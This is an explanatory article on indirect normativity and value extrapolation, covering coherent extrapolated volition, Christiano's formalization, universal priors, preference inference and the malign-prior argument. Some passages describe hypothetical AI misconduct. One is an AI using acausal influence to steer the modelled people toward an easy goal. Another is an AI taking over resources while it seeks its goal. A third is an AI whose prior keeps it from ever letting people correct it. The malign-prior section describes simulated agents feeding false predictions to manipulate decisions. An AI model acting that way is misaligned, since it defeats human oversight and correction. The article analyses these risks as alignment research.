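# The priors, decision theory and other reasoning an AI needs before it can extrapolate human values

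## Value extrapolation and the reasoning it presupposes

Indirect normativity is an approach to AI alignment, the problem of getting artificial intelligence to pursue aims that people would endorse. Designers who take this approach give an AI a process that determines its values, rather than a list of values. The name comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In most versions, the AI has to work out what people would want if they knew more and reflected longer or better, and then act on the answer. Working this out is called value extrapolation, and the hypothetical reflection whose outcome the AI follows is called the idealized process. EA Forum's *Indirect normativity*, a short reference entry, gives the example of an AI whose values are those a rational agent would have under idealized conditions.

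Lists of values have two faults that make the indirect route attractive. First, a list that is slightly wrong can be disastrous. In an example from Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), an AI trained to make people smile might cover the solar system with tiny smiley faces. Second, even a good list would lock in the moral views of the time it was written, but people have changed their moral views before and presumably want to be able to do so again.

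An AI with indirect instructions, however, must reason before it knows which values to act on. It needs beliefs about people and the world, a way to handle conclusions it has not had time to compute, and a rule for choosing what to do in the meantime. If any of these is faulty, the AI may follow its instructions faithfully and still arrive at values that nobody would endorse on reflection.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

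Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at what later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, introduced his proposal with an example in which a man called Fred chooses between two boxes, one of which holds a diamond. Fred wants the diamond and asks for box A because he guesses it is there, but it is in box B. Somebody who knows this and gives him box A does what he asked but doesn't help him. In the sense Yudkowsky calls "volition", Fred wanted box B all along, because he would have chosen it if he had known where the diamond was.

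The extrapolation in the box example is so short that it is easy to overlook. Yudkowsky then supposes that Fred is a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of artificial intelligence, and asks what Fred would want the code of a benevolent AI to look like. To answer, one has to imagine a Fred with years of education who has settled moral questions that the present Fred does not know how to ask. Different possible futures would produce different Freds, who would probably write different AIs. Extrapolation needs a procedure for getting from the present Fred to his volition, which Yudkowsky calls the dynamic. Its inputs are what the AI knows about Fred (perhaps a complete readout of his brain state) and other facts the AI knows, such as which box contains the diamond.

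An error in that second input can make the AI wrong about what Fred wants. Suppose the AI falsely believes that the diamond is in box A. When it imagines a better-informed Fred, it will give him that false belief and conclude that he wants the empty box. It will reach this wrong conclusion even if it has made no mistake about Fred's character or desires.

Yudkowsky's definition for humanity as a whole has several conditions, which he admits are poetic. The AI should look for what people would wish if they *knew more*, as with the diamond, and *thought faster*, which includes thinking better. A person with an elaborate plan for reaching a banana might see a simple one after another week's thought. The AI should also ask what people would wish if they were *more the people they wished they were*. Fred, for example, hates Steve and has decided to murder him, but he also believes that hatred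 never justifies killing. A Fred with less hatred would be horrified by the plan, so the murder is not part of his volition. Finally, the AI should ask what people would wish if they had *grown up farther together*, because a person who did all his reflecting alone in a padded cell would be a poor guide.

The AI then acts where these extrapolated wishes agree. Agreement depends on how strong and clear the wishes are as well as how many people hold them, so a strong and clear preference of 10% of humanity may outweigh a weak and confused preference of 60%. The extrapolation should itself proceed as people would wish it to, so the process can revise its own rules or replace itself.

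Yudkowsky proposed three rough measures of how far to trust such a result. *Spread* is how unpredictable a person's extrapolated wishes are. *Muddle* is self-contradiction, as when someone would not want a banana if he got one but would complain if he didn't get one. *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the volition to the person as he is now. All three should limit what the AI actively brings about more than what it prevents. If our remote and incomprehensible future selves will probably place a huge value on cheesecake, that is a fair reason to stop people from destroying cheesecakes but a poor reason to fill everybody's life with them. When spread and muddle grow too large, a young AI should leave the problem pending rather than guess, and call a programmer, suspend itself, or shut down in a controlled way.

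This is a sensible precaution, but it depends on the same reasoning it is meant to check. To notice that Fred's later opinions are hard to predict, the AI must first assign probabilities to the opinions he might reach. If it starts out too sure of how people develop, it will find little spread and carry on.

### Bostrom's list of design choices

Yudkowsky's essay is mostly about the goal. Bostrom, in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), set the goal beside the other things that a designer must settle. His thirteenth chapter gives a list of components with four headings:

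- Goal content: what objective the AI should pursue, and how it should interpret the description of that objective.
- Decision theory: which rule the AI should use to choose among actions.
- Epistemology: what probabilities the AI should start from, and how it should reason about its own place among possible observers.
- Ratification: whether people should review the AI's plans before it carries them out, and by what procedure.

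Coherent extrapolated volition falls under goal content, so a team could adopt it in full and still leave the other headings blank. Two of those headings, decision theory and epistemology, cover how the AI reasons. They also affect the goal directly, because an AI whose goal is "whatever people would want on reflection" has to use its epistemology to find out what that is. An AI with a fixed goal, such as making paperclips, can know its goal even if its epistemology is bad.

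Bostrom thought designers could get some items slightly wrong and should care more about avoiding catastrophic error than about reaching the best possible design, partly because the resources of the accessible universe are so large that some waste would be acceptable. He also hoped that an AI with roughly sound foundations would notice and repair its remaining faults, and so reach the same result as one that started out perfect. He was fairly relaxed about epistemology, because a wide range of starting probabilities should lead a superintelligence to much the same beliefs once it has enough data, provided they are not so extreme that they stop it from learning. He thought decision theory carried a larger risk of irrecoverable error, because an AI that starts with a bad enough rule may see no reason to switch to a better one, even though it could do so at any time.

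### Christiano's formalization

It is hard to say whether a fault in the AI's reasoning would matter while the idealized process is described only in poetic terms. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, gave a precise definition in *A formalization of indirect normativity* (2012). He claimed only that it was, as far as he knew, the first precise specification of a goal that would not obviously lead to terrible consequences if an AI pursued it without restriction. He did not offer it as an adequate solution. When he announced it on the forum LessWrong, in *Formalizing Value Extrapolation*, he added that nobody would want to run an AI with these values. He defined them precisely so that people could state their objections exactly.

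The construction starts from data about one human being, such as neuroimaging data. A search through possible mathematical models finds one that explains the data, and this model, H, represents the person. H is then placed in a hypothetical environment, T, which contains a computer with unlimited power. The computer could be defined mathematically as a Turing machine, the standard abstract model of a computer, or by a formal specification of Python running with unlimited memory. The modelled person can use it for as long as it takes to work out what is worth wanting. Christiano expected the person to begin by making the environment pleasant to live in and creating colleagues, perhaps emulations of other people or copies of himself. The person's final output determines the AI's goal, a utility function U that assigns a number to each possible state of affairs according to how good it is.

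No machine ever has to run all this. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* (2023), a blog post critical of the scheme, compares it with a definition such as "the number of primes below 2^(2^100)". The number exists and the definition is exact, although nobody can count that far. In the same way U is a definite mathematical object, and the AI can form opinions about it without computing it. (In the discussion of his announcement Christiano preferred an output that was a single number, which the AI would try to make large, to an output that was a function of the state of the world. The function is easier to follow, and Christiano himself used it in later work.)

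Much of the criticism concerns whether U would be any good. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* objects that modelling decisions conceal value decisions, such as whether to include hunger in the model. Hungry people are less charitable and think less clearly, but human sympathy may rest partly on the capacity to suffer from hunger, so the choice is an ethical one even though it looks like engineering. *Extrapolating values without outsourcing*, a reply to Christiano on LessWrong, objects that the definition formalizes handing the problem to simulated people but omits the details of how they would extrapolate values. Commenters on *Formalizing Value Extrapolation* worried that small early choices about the environment might send the whole process in different directions. Christiano conceded that a person who discovered he was hypothetical might change his mind about the moral importance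 of hypothetical people.

These doubts all concern the idealized process. Even if somebody answered every one of them, so that the definition picked out exactly the right U, the AI would still not know what U is. It would have to act using the definition, some data and finite computing power.

### The AI's task as a formula

Christiano later wrote the task down compactly in Arbital's *Indirect decision theory*, an essay on a site for explanatory articles. The AI should choose the action *a* that maximizes

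E[U(w) | do(a)]

Here *w* is a possible world, meaning a complete way that things might go, and U(w) is how good the person would judge that world to be after idealized reflection. E stands for the expected value, an average in which likelier worlds count for more, and do(a) stands for the AI's performing the action. Christiano remarked at once that he had specified neither the meaning of do(a) nor the probabilities of the worlds. With the average written out, the gaps are easier to see:

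E[U(w) | do(a)] = Σ P(w | do(a)) × Û(w)

The sum runs over all possible worlds, and all of the AI's reasoning enters it through two factors. P(w | do(a)) is the probability that the AI gives to world *w* if it does *a*. Û(w) is the AI's best estimate of U(w), since it cannot compute the real value.

The *prior* is the set of probabilities a reasoner gives to hypotheses before seeing any evidence. The AI needs one to arrive at P(w | do(a)), because observations only adjust probabilities that are already there. Christiano's scheme also needs a prior at an earlier point, to favour one model as H when many may fit the same brain data. Participants in the 2012 discussion assumed that the AI would use a universal prior, which considers every program that could produce the data and gives shorter ones more weight.

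*Anthropic uncertainty* is uncertainty about which observer one is, among all those with the same evidence. It also affects P(w | do(a)), because the AI has to decide how much its having these observations favours worlds with many such observers over worlds with few. This uncertainty could arise under Christiano's proposal to let the modelled people simulate the AI while they decide how to judge it, because a simulated AI might have the same evidence as the one outside the simulation.

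*Logical uncertainty* is uncertainty about facts that follow from what one already knows but that one has not computed. Û(w) comes from this uncertainty, because the definition of U already settles the answer, as the definition of the number of primes does, but the AI has to guess it. How well it guesses can change what it does. For example, suppose the AI can drain a wetland to build a city. In invented numbers, the plan is worth 10 if people would, on reflection, not mind, and −50 if they would treasure the wetland. An AI that gives the second possibility a probability of 10% expects 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, so it builds. At 20% it expects 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 50 = −2, so it leaves the wetland alone, even though the people, the wetland and the true U are the same.

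A *decision theory* is a rule for choosing an action, given beliefs and values. People who disagree about the right rule disagree about how to interpret do(a) in the formula. Causal decision theory picks the action whose physical effects are best, and evidential decision theory picks the action that would be the best news about the world. Under updateless or logical decision theories, an agent chooses as if it were setting the output of its decision procedure wherever anyone runs or predicts that procedure.

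The choice of decision theory matters for Christiano's scheme. The modelled people are hypothetical, so the AI can't physically affect them, and a causal reasoner would treat their verdict as fixed. But if they predict the AI while they deliberate, an updateless reasoner may count its own choice as having some bearing on what they conclude. Philosophers call this acausal influence, meaning influence between agents who never interact but who predict or resemble one another. A commenter on *Formalizing Value Extrapolation* feared that the AI would use it to get the modelled people to output a goal that was easy to maximize, and came to regard this as a strong argument against indirect normativity in general. Another answered that the modelled people should take no input from the AI and should report their result blindly. That would prevent this influence, but it would also remove the freedom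 to simulate the AI that Christiano had wanted to give them.

Both factors also assume an agent that acts on the world *w* from outside, but a real AI is part of *w*. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an informal survey, lists obstacles to formalizing good reasoning for agents that are part of the world they reason about, including that the agent's model of the world has to fit inside the world, and that the agent must reason about itself as a physical system whose parts can change or work against one another. Filling the gaps that Christiano pointed to therefore takes more than choosing among finished theories.

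### The argument that the machinery comes first

The worry about reasoning machinery can now take the form of an explicit argument.

1. An AI that follows an idealized process must infer what the process would conclude, because it cannot carry the process out.
2. The AI must also choose: what to investigate, what to do while it is unsure of the verdict, and what to do about its best estimate.
3. Inference needs a prior, an anthropic assumption and a treatment of logical uncertainty, and choice needs a decision theory.
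4. The AI cannot take its starting machinery from the verdict, because it uses that machinery to look for the verdict.
5. An error in the starting machinery may therefore change what the AI takes the verdict to be, or what it does before it has one.
6. So a correct definition of the idealized process does not guarantee that the AI will act on the values the process would endorse.

Few people dispute premise 1. LessWrong's entry *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* describes the AI as predicting what idealized people would want. In 2012, one of Christiano's defenders insisted that the AI only needs to reason about the program's likely output. Even an AI with enough computing power to run the program would have to infer the right H from data.

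Premise 2 is also fairly safe to assume, and the same discussion shows why it matters. One commenter pointed out that an AI might consume a vast amount of the universe's resources to find out what its goal was, with no moral guidance until then. The reply was that an AI clever enough to take over the world for this purpose could also work out that it should do so without wrecking anything. Both sides were arguing about choices the AI makes before it knows the verdict.

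People disagree about how literally to take premise 3. In the Arbital essay, Christiano doubts that a superintelligent system would calculate an expected value for every action and then take the best one; it might have to think about how to think, and nobody has a clear picture of its internal structure. Such a system may have no component that an engineer could label "prior" or "decision theory", but it would still generalize from its data in one of several possible ways and take one of several possible actions. Someone who accepts premise 3 will say that this is enough for the premise to hold. A sceptic may answer that faults in the explicit theories need not carry over to habits that merely resemble them.

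Premise 4 is disputed more strongly. Yudkowsky's dynamic can rewrite itself, and Christiano proposed letting idealized reflection settle the decision theory and the probabilities along with the values. Someone in the 2012 discussion suggested that the AI might ask the modelled person which prior to use. The reply was that it could, but that it would need some operating principles to begin with, and these would have to be good enough to allow for their own correction. Bostrom had the same reservation about leaving the choice of decision theory to the AI, since it would need an interim rule to govern the search. The two camps disagree about how good the AI's initial reasoning has to be, and whether the ordinary competence at reasoning that any powerful AI would need anyway is enough.

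Premise 5 is only that an error *may* get through, and the most open part of the argument is how often that would happen. Bostrom's remarks about getting close enough support both higher and lower estimates. If different priors converge as evidence comes in, an AI with a mildly bad prior will reach much the same estimate of U as one with a good prior. But evidence about the world does not obviously correct a rule for choosing actions, and an AI judges any proposed replacement by the rule it already has. A reasoning rule is reflectively stable if an agent following it would choose to keep it. Good rules ought to be reflectively stable, but some bad ones may be too.

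## Priors: why data alone settle neither beliefs nor values

Bostrom could be relaxed about epistemology because he expected evidence to remove most differences in starting probabilities. The universal prior gives that expectation its best support. Ray Solomonoff introduced it in 1964 as a starting point from which a reasoner could learn any pattern that a computer can generate, and there are proved limits on how badly such a reasoner can do. If the starting point matters even for this reasoner, it will matter for reasoners with cruder priors too.

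### The universal prior and its guarantee

Suppose the AI receives all its observations as one long string of 0s and 1s. Choose a universal Turing machine U, which is a computer that can run any program, and write its programs in bits as well. The universal prior probability of a string x is

M(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p))

The sum runs over the programs p that make U print a string beginning with x, and ℓ(p) is the length of p in bits. Adding surplus bits to the end of a program does not make it count again. A 3-bit program adds 1/8 to the sum and a 13-bit program adds 1/8,192, so short programs dominate. M(x) is roughly the chance that U would print x if its input were random coin flips. To find the probability that the next bit is a 1, the AI divides M(x1) by M(x), where x1 is x followed by a 1. After ten zeros it will normally expect another zero, because a program that prints zeros forever is shorter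 than one that prints ten zeros and then switches to ones.

M is also, in effect, a weighted average of all computable hypotheses about where the data come from. A hypothesis μ has weight 2^(−K(μ)), where K(μ) is the length of its shortest program. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, shows how quickly a bound on the total prediction error follows. If μ is the true hypothesis, the average cannot be smaller than μ's own contribution to it:

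M(x) ≥ 2^(−K(μ)) × μ(x)

and therefore

−log M(x) ≤ −log μ(x) + K(μ)

The left side is the AI's total log loss, a penalty that grows as the predictor gives less probability to what happens. Over the whole stream of data, the AI loses at most K(μ) bits more than a predictor that knew the truth from the start. If the shortest program for the truth is 1,000 bits long, the extra loss never exceeds 1,000 bits, even after a billion observations. Leike and Hutter state in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) that, for a sequence without randomness, the number of wrong predictions is at most a fixed multiple of K.

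This guarantee is strong, but it covers only the bits the AI receives. An AI could meet it perfectly and still be wrong about a question whose answer never appears in its data.

### No computer can run it, and no machine is neutral

Adding up the sum in M(x) requires knowing which programs eventually print x, but some programs run forever, and no general method can identify them in advance. A computable shortcut would also fall short, because no computable predictor learns every computable pattern, as the philosopher Hilary Putnam showed in 1963. Given any such predictor, a computer can generate a sequence by writing down, at each step, the bit to which the predictor assigns the lower probability. The predictor then never gives the actual next bit more than a 50% chance.

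One can approximate M by searching for programs for a limited time. Sterkenburg points out that the approximations to M(x) only improve with more computing time, but that a prediction is a ratio of two such numbers, and the ratio may get worse before it gets better.

The other difficulty is that a program's length depends on the machine that runs it. Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, imagines a "gruesome" machine on which "ten zeros, then ones" has a shorter program than "zeros forever". (The name comes from Nelson Goodman's *grue*, which describes emeralds that are either green and already observed or blue and not yet observed.) An AI whose prior was based on this machine would expect a 1 after ten zeros, and its prior would be as universal as any other.

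Any universal machine can imitate any other with an interpreter of some fixed length, c bits, so program lengths on the two machines differ by at most c and the resulting priors by at most a constant factor. According to *Realism about the external world* (2026), the usual practice in the field is to treat the choice of machine as largely insignificant and prove only theorems that hold for all machines. But the constant can be enormous. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026) examines predictors that have learned to imitate the universal prior imperfectly. When the machine changes, their guarantee keeps its form, but the error from imperfect imitation may count up to 4^c times as much. For an interpreter of only 100 bits, 4^c is about 10^60.

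*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) recommends that everyone use a minimal machine as a common reference, after which the specific choice should matter little. This would end the disagreement among people who accept the convention, but it would not show that their machine favours true hypotheses about human reflection. Averaging over all machines does not produce a neutral prior either, because the average still belongs to the same class of priors, as *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) proves.

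Neth argues that the standard defences of the universal prior undermine each other. Defenders answer the objection that the choice of machine is arbitrary by saying that priors for different machines almost surely converge as data accumulate. They answer the objection that nobody can use an uncomputable prior by saying that a computable approximation will do. But the convergence theorem requires the two priors to agree about which events have probability zero. By Putnam's argument, every computable prior gives probability zero to some computable sequence, and two approximations may exclude different sequences. They are then not guaranteed to converge, and the same evidence may even drive them towards maximal disagreement.

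Designers could require all acceptable approximations to exclude the same sequences, but that would be a substantive assumption about the world, which a universal prior was meant to avoid. Neth also considers the reply that an AI might hold the true universal prior and use approximations only to calculate, but doubts that a physical system can hold a prior it cannot compute. The dilemma shows that convergence *can* fail, but not how often it would. Approximations based on two ordinary programming languages may well agree about everything an AI ever encounters, but that agreement would be due to the designers' choice of ordinary languages.

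### A prior that stops an agent from finding out

Convergence theorems describe a reasoner that only watches a stream of data, but an AI's actions affect which data it gets. Leike and Hutter studied AIXI, a theoretical agent that uses a universal prior and picks the actions with the highest expected reward. They constructed universal priors that make it behave absurdly.

The "dogmatic prior" can be built from any computable policy (a rule for what to do in every situation), such as "do nothing". It includes an environment called Hell, which behaves like the ordinary universal mixture as long as the agent follows the policy, but gives zero reward forever once the agent deviates. The prior gives Hell a weight of 1/2 and the ordinary mixture a weight of ε/2, where ε is small. If ε is 0.01, Hell has 1/1.01 of the total weight, so the agent believes it is in Hell with a probability of about 99%.

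While the agent obeys, Hell and the ordinary mixture predict the same observations, so its 99% belief in Hell never changes. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so the agent expects less than 0.01 from disobeying. It will do nothing as long as it expects more than 0.01 from doing nothing, and its belief in Hell will never lead it to make a false prediction about anything it sees.

Nobody would choose this prior on purpose, but it is hard to exclude by a formal rule. The machine that defines it can simulate the ordinary machine with only 7 extra bits when ε is 0.01. For the ordinary machine to simulate this one, the interpreter must contain a description of the policy, but a policy such as "do nothing" has a very short description. Leike and Hutter consider requiring short interpreters in both directions, but object that this only moves the arbitrary choice to the reference machine. Extra exploration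 would help the agent escape the prior, but would require actions that the agent considers very likely to be harmful or dangerous.

An AI trying to learn people's idealized values could get stuck in the same way. If it were sure enough that letting people correct it would end in catastrophe, it would never let them, so it would never find out it was wrong.

### An example with ten bits

An AI can also be stuck with its prior even if it avoids no experiments. In the wetland decision, suppose the AI has two models of humanity, A and B, that fit every recorded choice, conversation and brain scan equally well. A predicts that people who reflected for ten thousand years would not mind losing the wetland, while B predicts that they would treasure it. A's program is 10 bits shorter than B's, so the AI starts with odds of 2^10 to 1, or 1,024 to 1, in favour of A.

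Evidence changes the odds by Bayes' rule:

new odds = old odds × P(data | A) / P(data | B)

The two models give the same probability to every further choice, conversation and scan, so the fraction is always 1, and after a million more brain scans the odds are still 1,024 to 1. With the same payoffs as before, 10 and −50, the AI expects (1,024 × 10 − 50) / 1,025, or about 9.9, from draining the wetland, so it drains it. On a machine that made B the shorter program by 10 bits, which is little more than one character of ordinary program text, the AI would expect about −49.9 and leave the wetland alone.

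Data on how people reflect in circumstances where the models disagree could help. Four independent observations, each nine times as likely under B, would shift the odds to about 6 to 1 in favour of B. The AI would have some evidence like this, because people reflect in ordinary life and history contains a record of moral change. But nobody can observe the long and idealized reflection that the AI's instructions refer to.

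Sterkenburg doubts that the theory of the universal prior supports favouring A on the grounds that simple hypotheses are more often true. The proof that the prior is reliable requires only that every hypothesis in the class has some weight, not that shorter programs have more. Where the data do not settle the question, the error bound therefore gives no reason to trust A's ten-bit advantage. A short program might even fit the data because it contains agents who shape its output for their own ends. Neural networks do not run the universal prior, but their training also favours some of the functions that fit the data over others.

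### Splitting behaviour into wants and mistakes

Models A and B make different predictions about what people would conclude. Even if the AI could predict everything a person would do in any situation, including what she would conclude, it might still not know what she wants.

Inverse reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that infers an agent's goals from its behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person by two components. Her reward function, R, assigns a number to each action in each situation, according to how much she values it. Her planner, p, turns a reward function into behaviour, and contains all her rationality and all her biases. Together they produce her policy, π:

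p(R) = π

The AI wants to know R. To make its task as easy as possible, Armstrong and Mindermann assume that it knows π perfectly. Take a woman called Ann who eats cake whenever somebody offers it. At least three ways of splitting her policy fit everything she does:

- *Fully rational.* R gives 1 to whatever Ann does and 0 to everything else, and her planner picks the action with the highest reward. She wants the cake.
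- *Anti-rational.* R gives −1 to whatever Ann does and 0 to everything else, and her planner picks the action with the lowest reward. She hates cake and always acts against her own interests.
- *Indifferent.* R is 0 everywhere, and her planner produces the same behaviour whatever R is. She wants nothing.

Most people who know Ann might prefer a fourth account that also fits, in which she wants to be healthy but often gives in to temptation. Any reward function fits, because one can always pair it with a planner that outputs π whatever the reward function is. Armstrong and Mindermann add, using an earlier result about corrupted rewards, that whatever the AI does, its loss under some reward function is at least half the worst possible loss.

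Most data fit too many hypotheses, and the usual remedy is to prefer simple ones. The paper's main result is that this remedy fails here.

1. Measure the complexity of a planner and reward function together by the length of the shortest program that produces them.
2. Anyone who has a pair that fits can recover π by applying p to R, which takes only a few more bits. So no pair that fits can be much simpler than π.
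3. Anyone who has π can construct each of the three splits above with a few more bits. So none of them is much more complex than π.
4. The three splits are therefore among the simplest of all the pairs that fit.
5. Take the true pair, whatever it is, and reverse both parts: replace R with −R, and the planner with one that treats −R as the old planner treated R. The behaviour is the same, and the reversal takes only a few bits. So simplicity cannot distinguish what a person wants from its exact opposite.

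Steps 1 to 4 do not show where the true pair ranks. Armstrong and Mindermann think it is much more complex than the three bad pairs. A reasonable account of a person would have to specify, for example, how strongly irrelevant numbers affect the price she will pay, and why the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. People from different cultures also disagree about what is rational, and one person may judge it differently on different occasions. Armstrong and Mindermann support their conjecture with such considerations but do not prove it. Step 5 does not depend on it, though, and being unable to tell R from −R is already a serious problem for an AI.

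The theorem also depends on the choice of machine, because it assumes a reasonable programming language in which it is easy to reverse a sign or search for a maximum. In a contrived language the true pair could have the one-character program "0", but somebody would need to know the true pair to design that language. Simplicity still fails to identify the true pair if we count a program's running time as well as its length, or if we penalize only the complexity of the planner or only that of the reward function.

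In another of Armstrong and Mindermann's examples, Alice has a strong poker hand, Bob is betting confidently, and Alice calls. She may want money and judge from her cards that she will win, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and judge from his confidence that he will. If Alice were a program with clearly named variables, we could tell which by reading the code, provided the names meant what they seemed to mean. We couldn't do the same with a scan of her brain, because it has no named variables.

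Christiano's construction partly avoids the problem because it only requires predicting what the modelled person would output after reflecting, which is a fact about her policy. But treating this output as her values assumes that long reflection in a good environment brings what she writes into line with what she wants. Yudkowsky's conditions depend more directly on the split between planner and values. An AI that imagines Fred with less hatred treats his hatred of Steve as a fault in his planner, but another split would make it one of his values.

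### Assumptions that could repair the inference

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the AI needs "normative assumptions", meaning assumptions about the planner or the reward function that nobody could deduce from observation. A common one is Boltzmann rationality, the assumption that people choose noisily but pick better options more often. This rules out an anti-rational Ann. But it also treats systematic mistakes as preferences, so if Ann regularly gives in to temptation, the AI will conclude that she wants the cake.

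They hope for something weaker, and have some reason to. People judge each other's motives and mistakes all the time and often agree, so they must already share assumptions that go beyond simplicity. The AI could certainly learn to predict what people say, but it couldn't learn these assumptions from speech alone, because speech is behaviour too. To count "I wish I hadn't eaten that" as evidence of what Ann wants, the AI must assume something about how her words relate to her wants. That assumption is modest, and the theorem leaves open whether a few like it would be enough.

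Later technical work on repairs has mostly added assumptions or tested how much they matter. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) surveys several attempts. Some researchers build known biases into the planner, such as giving too much weight to the near future. Chan and colleagues found in experiments that a wrong planner can lead to large errors about the reward, and that a less wrong one leads to smaller errors. Shah and colleagues tried to learn the planner from data in a separate step, but met significant practical difficulties. Observing a person in several environments can narrow down her reward function if the AI knows her planner, but in Armstrong and Mindermann's problem it does not. Skalse and Abate expect that no realistic model of human behaviour will be free of error, so they work out how wrong a model can be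 before it leads to wrong conclusions about the reward.

Newer methods still depend on the assumed planner. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) uses a convention to select one reward function from the many that fit, and acknowledges that this function may not be the agent's real one if the behavioural model is wrong. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers an agent that is still learning to act well, which is closer to a person who is still reflecting. An observer who assumes only that the agent's regret becomes negligible over time can learn its favourite action in each state but, in general, nothing about how it ranks the others. That would not be enough for the wetland decision, where the AI has to know how bad the loss would be. Boltzmann-type assumptions allow guarantees about the whole reward function, but a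 perfectly Boltzmann-rational agent would have to estimate its own rewards perfectly, which people cannot do.

### Which errors new evidence can correct

Some faults in a prior only delay an AI's learning. An AI that starts out believing people almost never change their moral views will meet people who do. Its predictions will fail, and it will soon correct its belief if it initially gave the truth a reasonable probability. Cases like this justify Bostrom's optimism, although the AI may do damage, such as draining wetlands, before it learns.

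Evidence cannot correct a fault when the rival hypotheses agree about everything the AI will observe. Designers can sometimes remedy this. The agent that believes in Hell could discover its mistake by disobeying once, so designers might make it explore, or avoid giving it a prior that makes harmless experiments look ruinous. In the ten-bit case, they could look for situations in which models A and B make different predictions. But the AI cannot learn by experiment whether Ann wants the cake or only gives in to it if both accounts predict the same action in every possible situation. The designers have to supply an assumption that separates the two, or a way for the AI to adopt one from people. In doing so, they take a position on which human habits are mistakes, which is partly a question about values.

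## The argument that the universal prior is malign

Models A and B in the wetland example were both plain descriptions of people, and one happened to be shorter. The universal prior also includes programs that fit the data because agents inside them produce it on purpose. In 2016 Christiano argued that such programs could hold much of the prior's weight, and that the agents would use that weight to influence anyone who relied on the prior. Such a prior is called *malign*. The debate has taken place mostly in blog posts and their comments, and LessWrong's *Malign Prior Arguments* collects many of them.

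### How agents could get into the prior

Suppose an AI uses the universal prior to predict what a woman will type next. One program could do this by simulating her and her room, but describing a room fully takes many bits. A program that simulates the whole universe from its beginning may be shorter, because the laws of physics and the initial conditions may be simple, although it also needs directions for finding her keyboard. Only a program's length affects its weight, so having to simulate billions of years before she is born doesn't reduce the second program's weight.

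Yet another program simulates a different universe, whose inhabitants simulate ours and report what she types. Such a program can be short even though it is roundabout. Mark Xu (2020), in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, invents a version of the Python language in which programmers must type every letter of a command ten times. The shortest way to write nearly any program in this language is to type one command that passes ordinary Python code to an ordinary Python interpreter. Any safety features of the invented language are then useless, because almost all the code runs in ordinary Python.

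Christiano's argument goes roughly as follows.

1. Short programs can describe whole universes. The Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die depending on how many of their neighbours are alive, fits into a few bytes and can produce very complicated patterns.
2. In some of these universes agents with preferences evolve, and over a long time they gain control of much of their surroundings.
3. The agents discover the laws of their universe and notice that a short program could generate it. Anyone who uses a universal prior therefore gives that program some weight.
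4. The program must also specify an output channel, such as the state of one particular cell at regular intervals. The agents work out which channels are simplest to specify and take control of them.
5. They look for people in other universes who are going to base an important decision on the universal prior. They write the data those people have already seen onto the channels, so their program keeps its weight while programs that predict badly lose theirs.
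6. When the decision comes, they write whatever continuation will lead those people to do what the agents want.

People could do a little of this themselves. The universal prior includes a program that simulates our universe and, every hour from the year 2100, prints 1 if there is a cubic metre of iron on the Moon and 0 if there isn't. We could determine its output by moving iron. This program is too complicated to have much weight, so agents who seriously wanted to influence the prior would look for simpler output channels.

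The agents' decision to start lying after a long run of correct predictions adds no length to the program, because it follows from the laws and initial conditions of their universe. This answers the objection that such a program must be longer than one that stays correct because it needs extra instructions for the switch.

The bound on the universal prior's total error does not rule this out either. Suppose programs with lying agents hold 90% of the weight when the AI asks its most important question, and all of them predict the wrong bit. The AI then gives the right bit a probability of 10%, a loss of log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits. If the shortest program for the truth is 1,000 bits long, the bound allows about 300 such mistakes, and even one may do serious harm if the question was what to do with the world.

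### Guessing how much weight the agents have

Xu tried to estimate how many bytes it would take to specify a universe with agents. Programmers who compete to write short code have written the Game of Life in 6 to 96 bytes, depending on the language. An 8-by-8-cell starting pattern takes another 8 bytes, and Xu guesses that intelligent life could develop from a pattern that small. With the 6-byte program and 2 bytes for the output channel, the total is about 16 bytes. He considers anything from 10 to 1,000 bytes reasonable.

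Xu compares this with the information the AI would already have when it used the prior for an important decision. Its data would show, among other things, that it was using a universal prior, which machine defined that prior, and that the decision was important. He guesses that this comes to at least a million bytes, though he admits that the reasoning may be backwards. Any program that still fits the data would then be at least a million bytes long, and describing a universe with agents would take up very little of that length.

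But an honest program also has to account for the same million bytes. The short description of the agents' universe helps them only if their whole program is about as short as the honest ones, and Xu accepts that this is the relevant comparison.

The agents can gain influence by choosing which worlds and decisions to target. Program lengths depend on the machine, so the agents will concentrate on worlds where people use a machine that makes the agents' own universe short to describe. Xu guesses that between one world in a million and one in a billion uses such a machine. By ignoring the rest, the agents can give the worlds they target a million to a billion times as much weight. If only one decision in a thousand is important, ignoring the others gains them another factor of 1,000.

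Together these factors come to between 10^9 and 10^12, or 30 to 40 bits. A universe of 16 bytes takes 128 bits to specify, so these factors can't make up for it by themselves. For the argument to work, an honest program must also use many bits on something for which the agents need fewer.

The agents' program is most likely to be shorter than an honest one in how it specifies the observer's location. After describing the laws of physics, an honest program still has to pick out one set of sensors from everything in the universe. If only one person in the history of a universe ever uses the universal prior to make a major decision, the agents can find her by looking for that event. If everyone used it every day, the same description would fit too many people to be much use. By this reasoning, the prior is least trustworthy on rare, very important questions, such as what humanity would want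 on reflection.

Wei Dai, a participant in the debate, compared the description lengths term by term, and Cole Wyeth (2025), in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, quotes the comparison. On a planet called Predictoria, people use the universal prior. In another universe, Adversaria, a civilization can run a trillion simulations of Predictoria at once and interfere with them at crucial moments. For simplicity both universes have the same laws of physics, P. With K(x | y) for the length of the shortest program that produces x from y, the lengths are:

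Real Predictoria: K(P) + K(ICs_P | P) + K(Ptr_P | …)

One simulation: K(P) + K(ICs_A | P) + K(Ptr_Sim | …)

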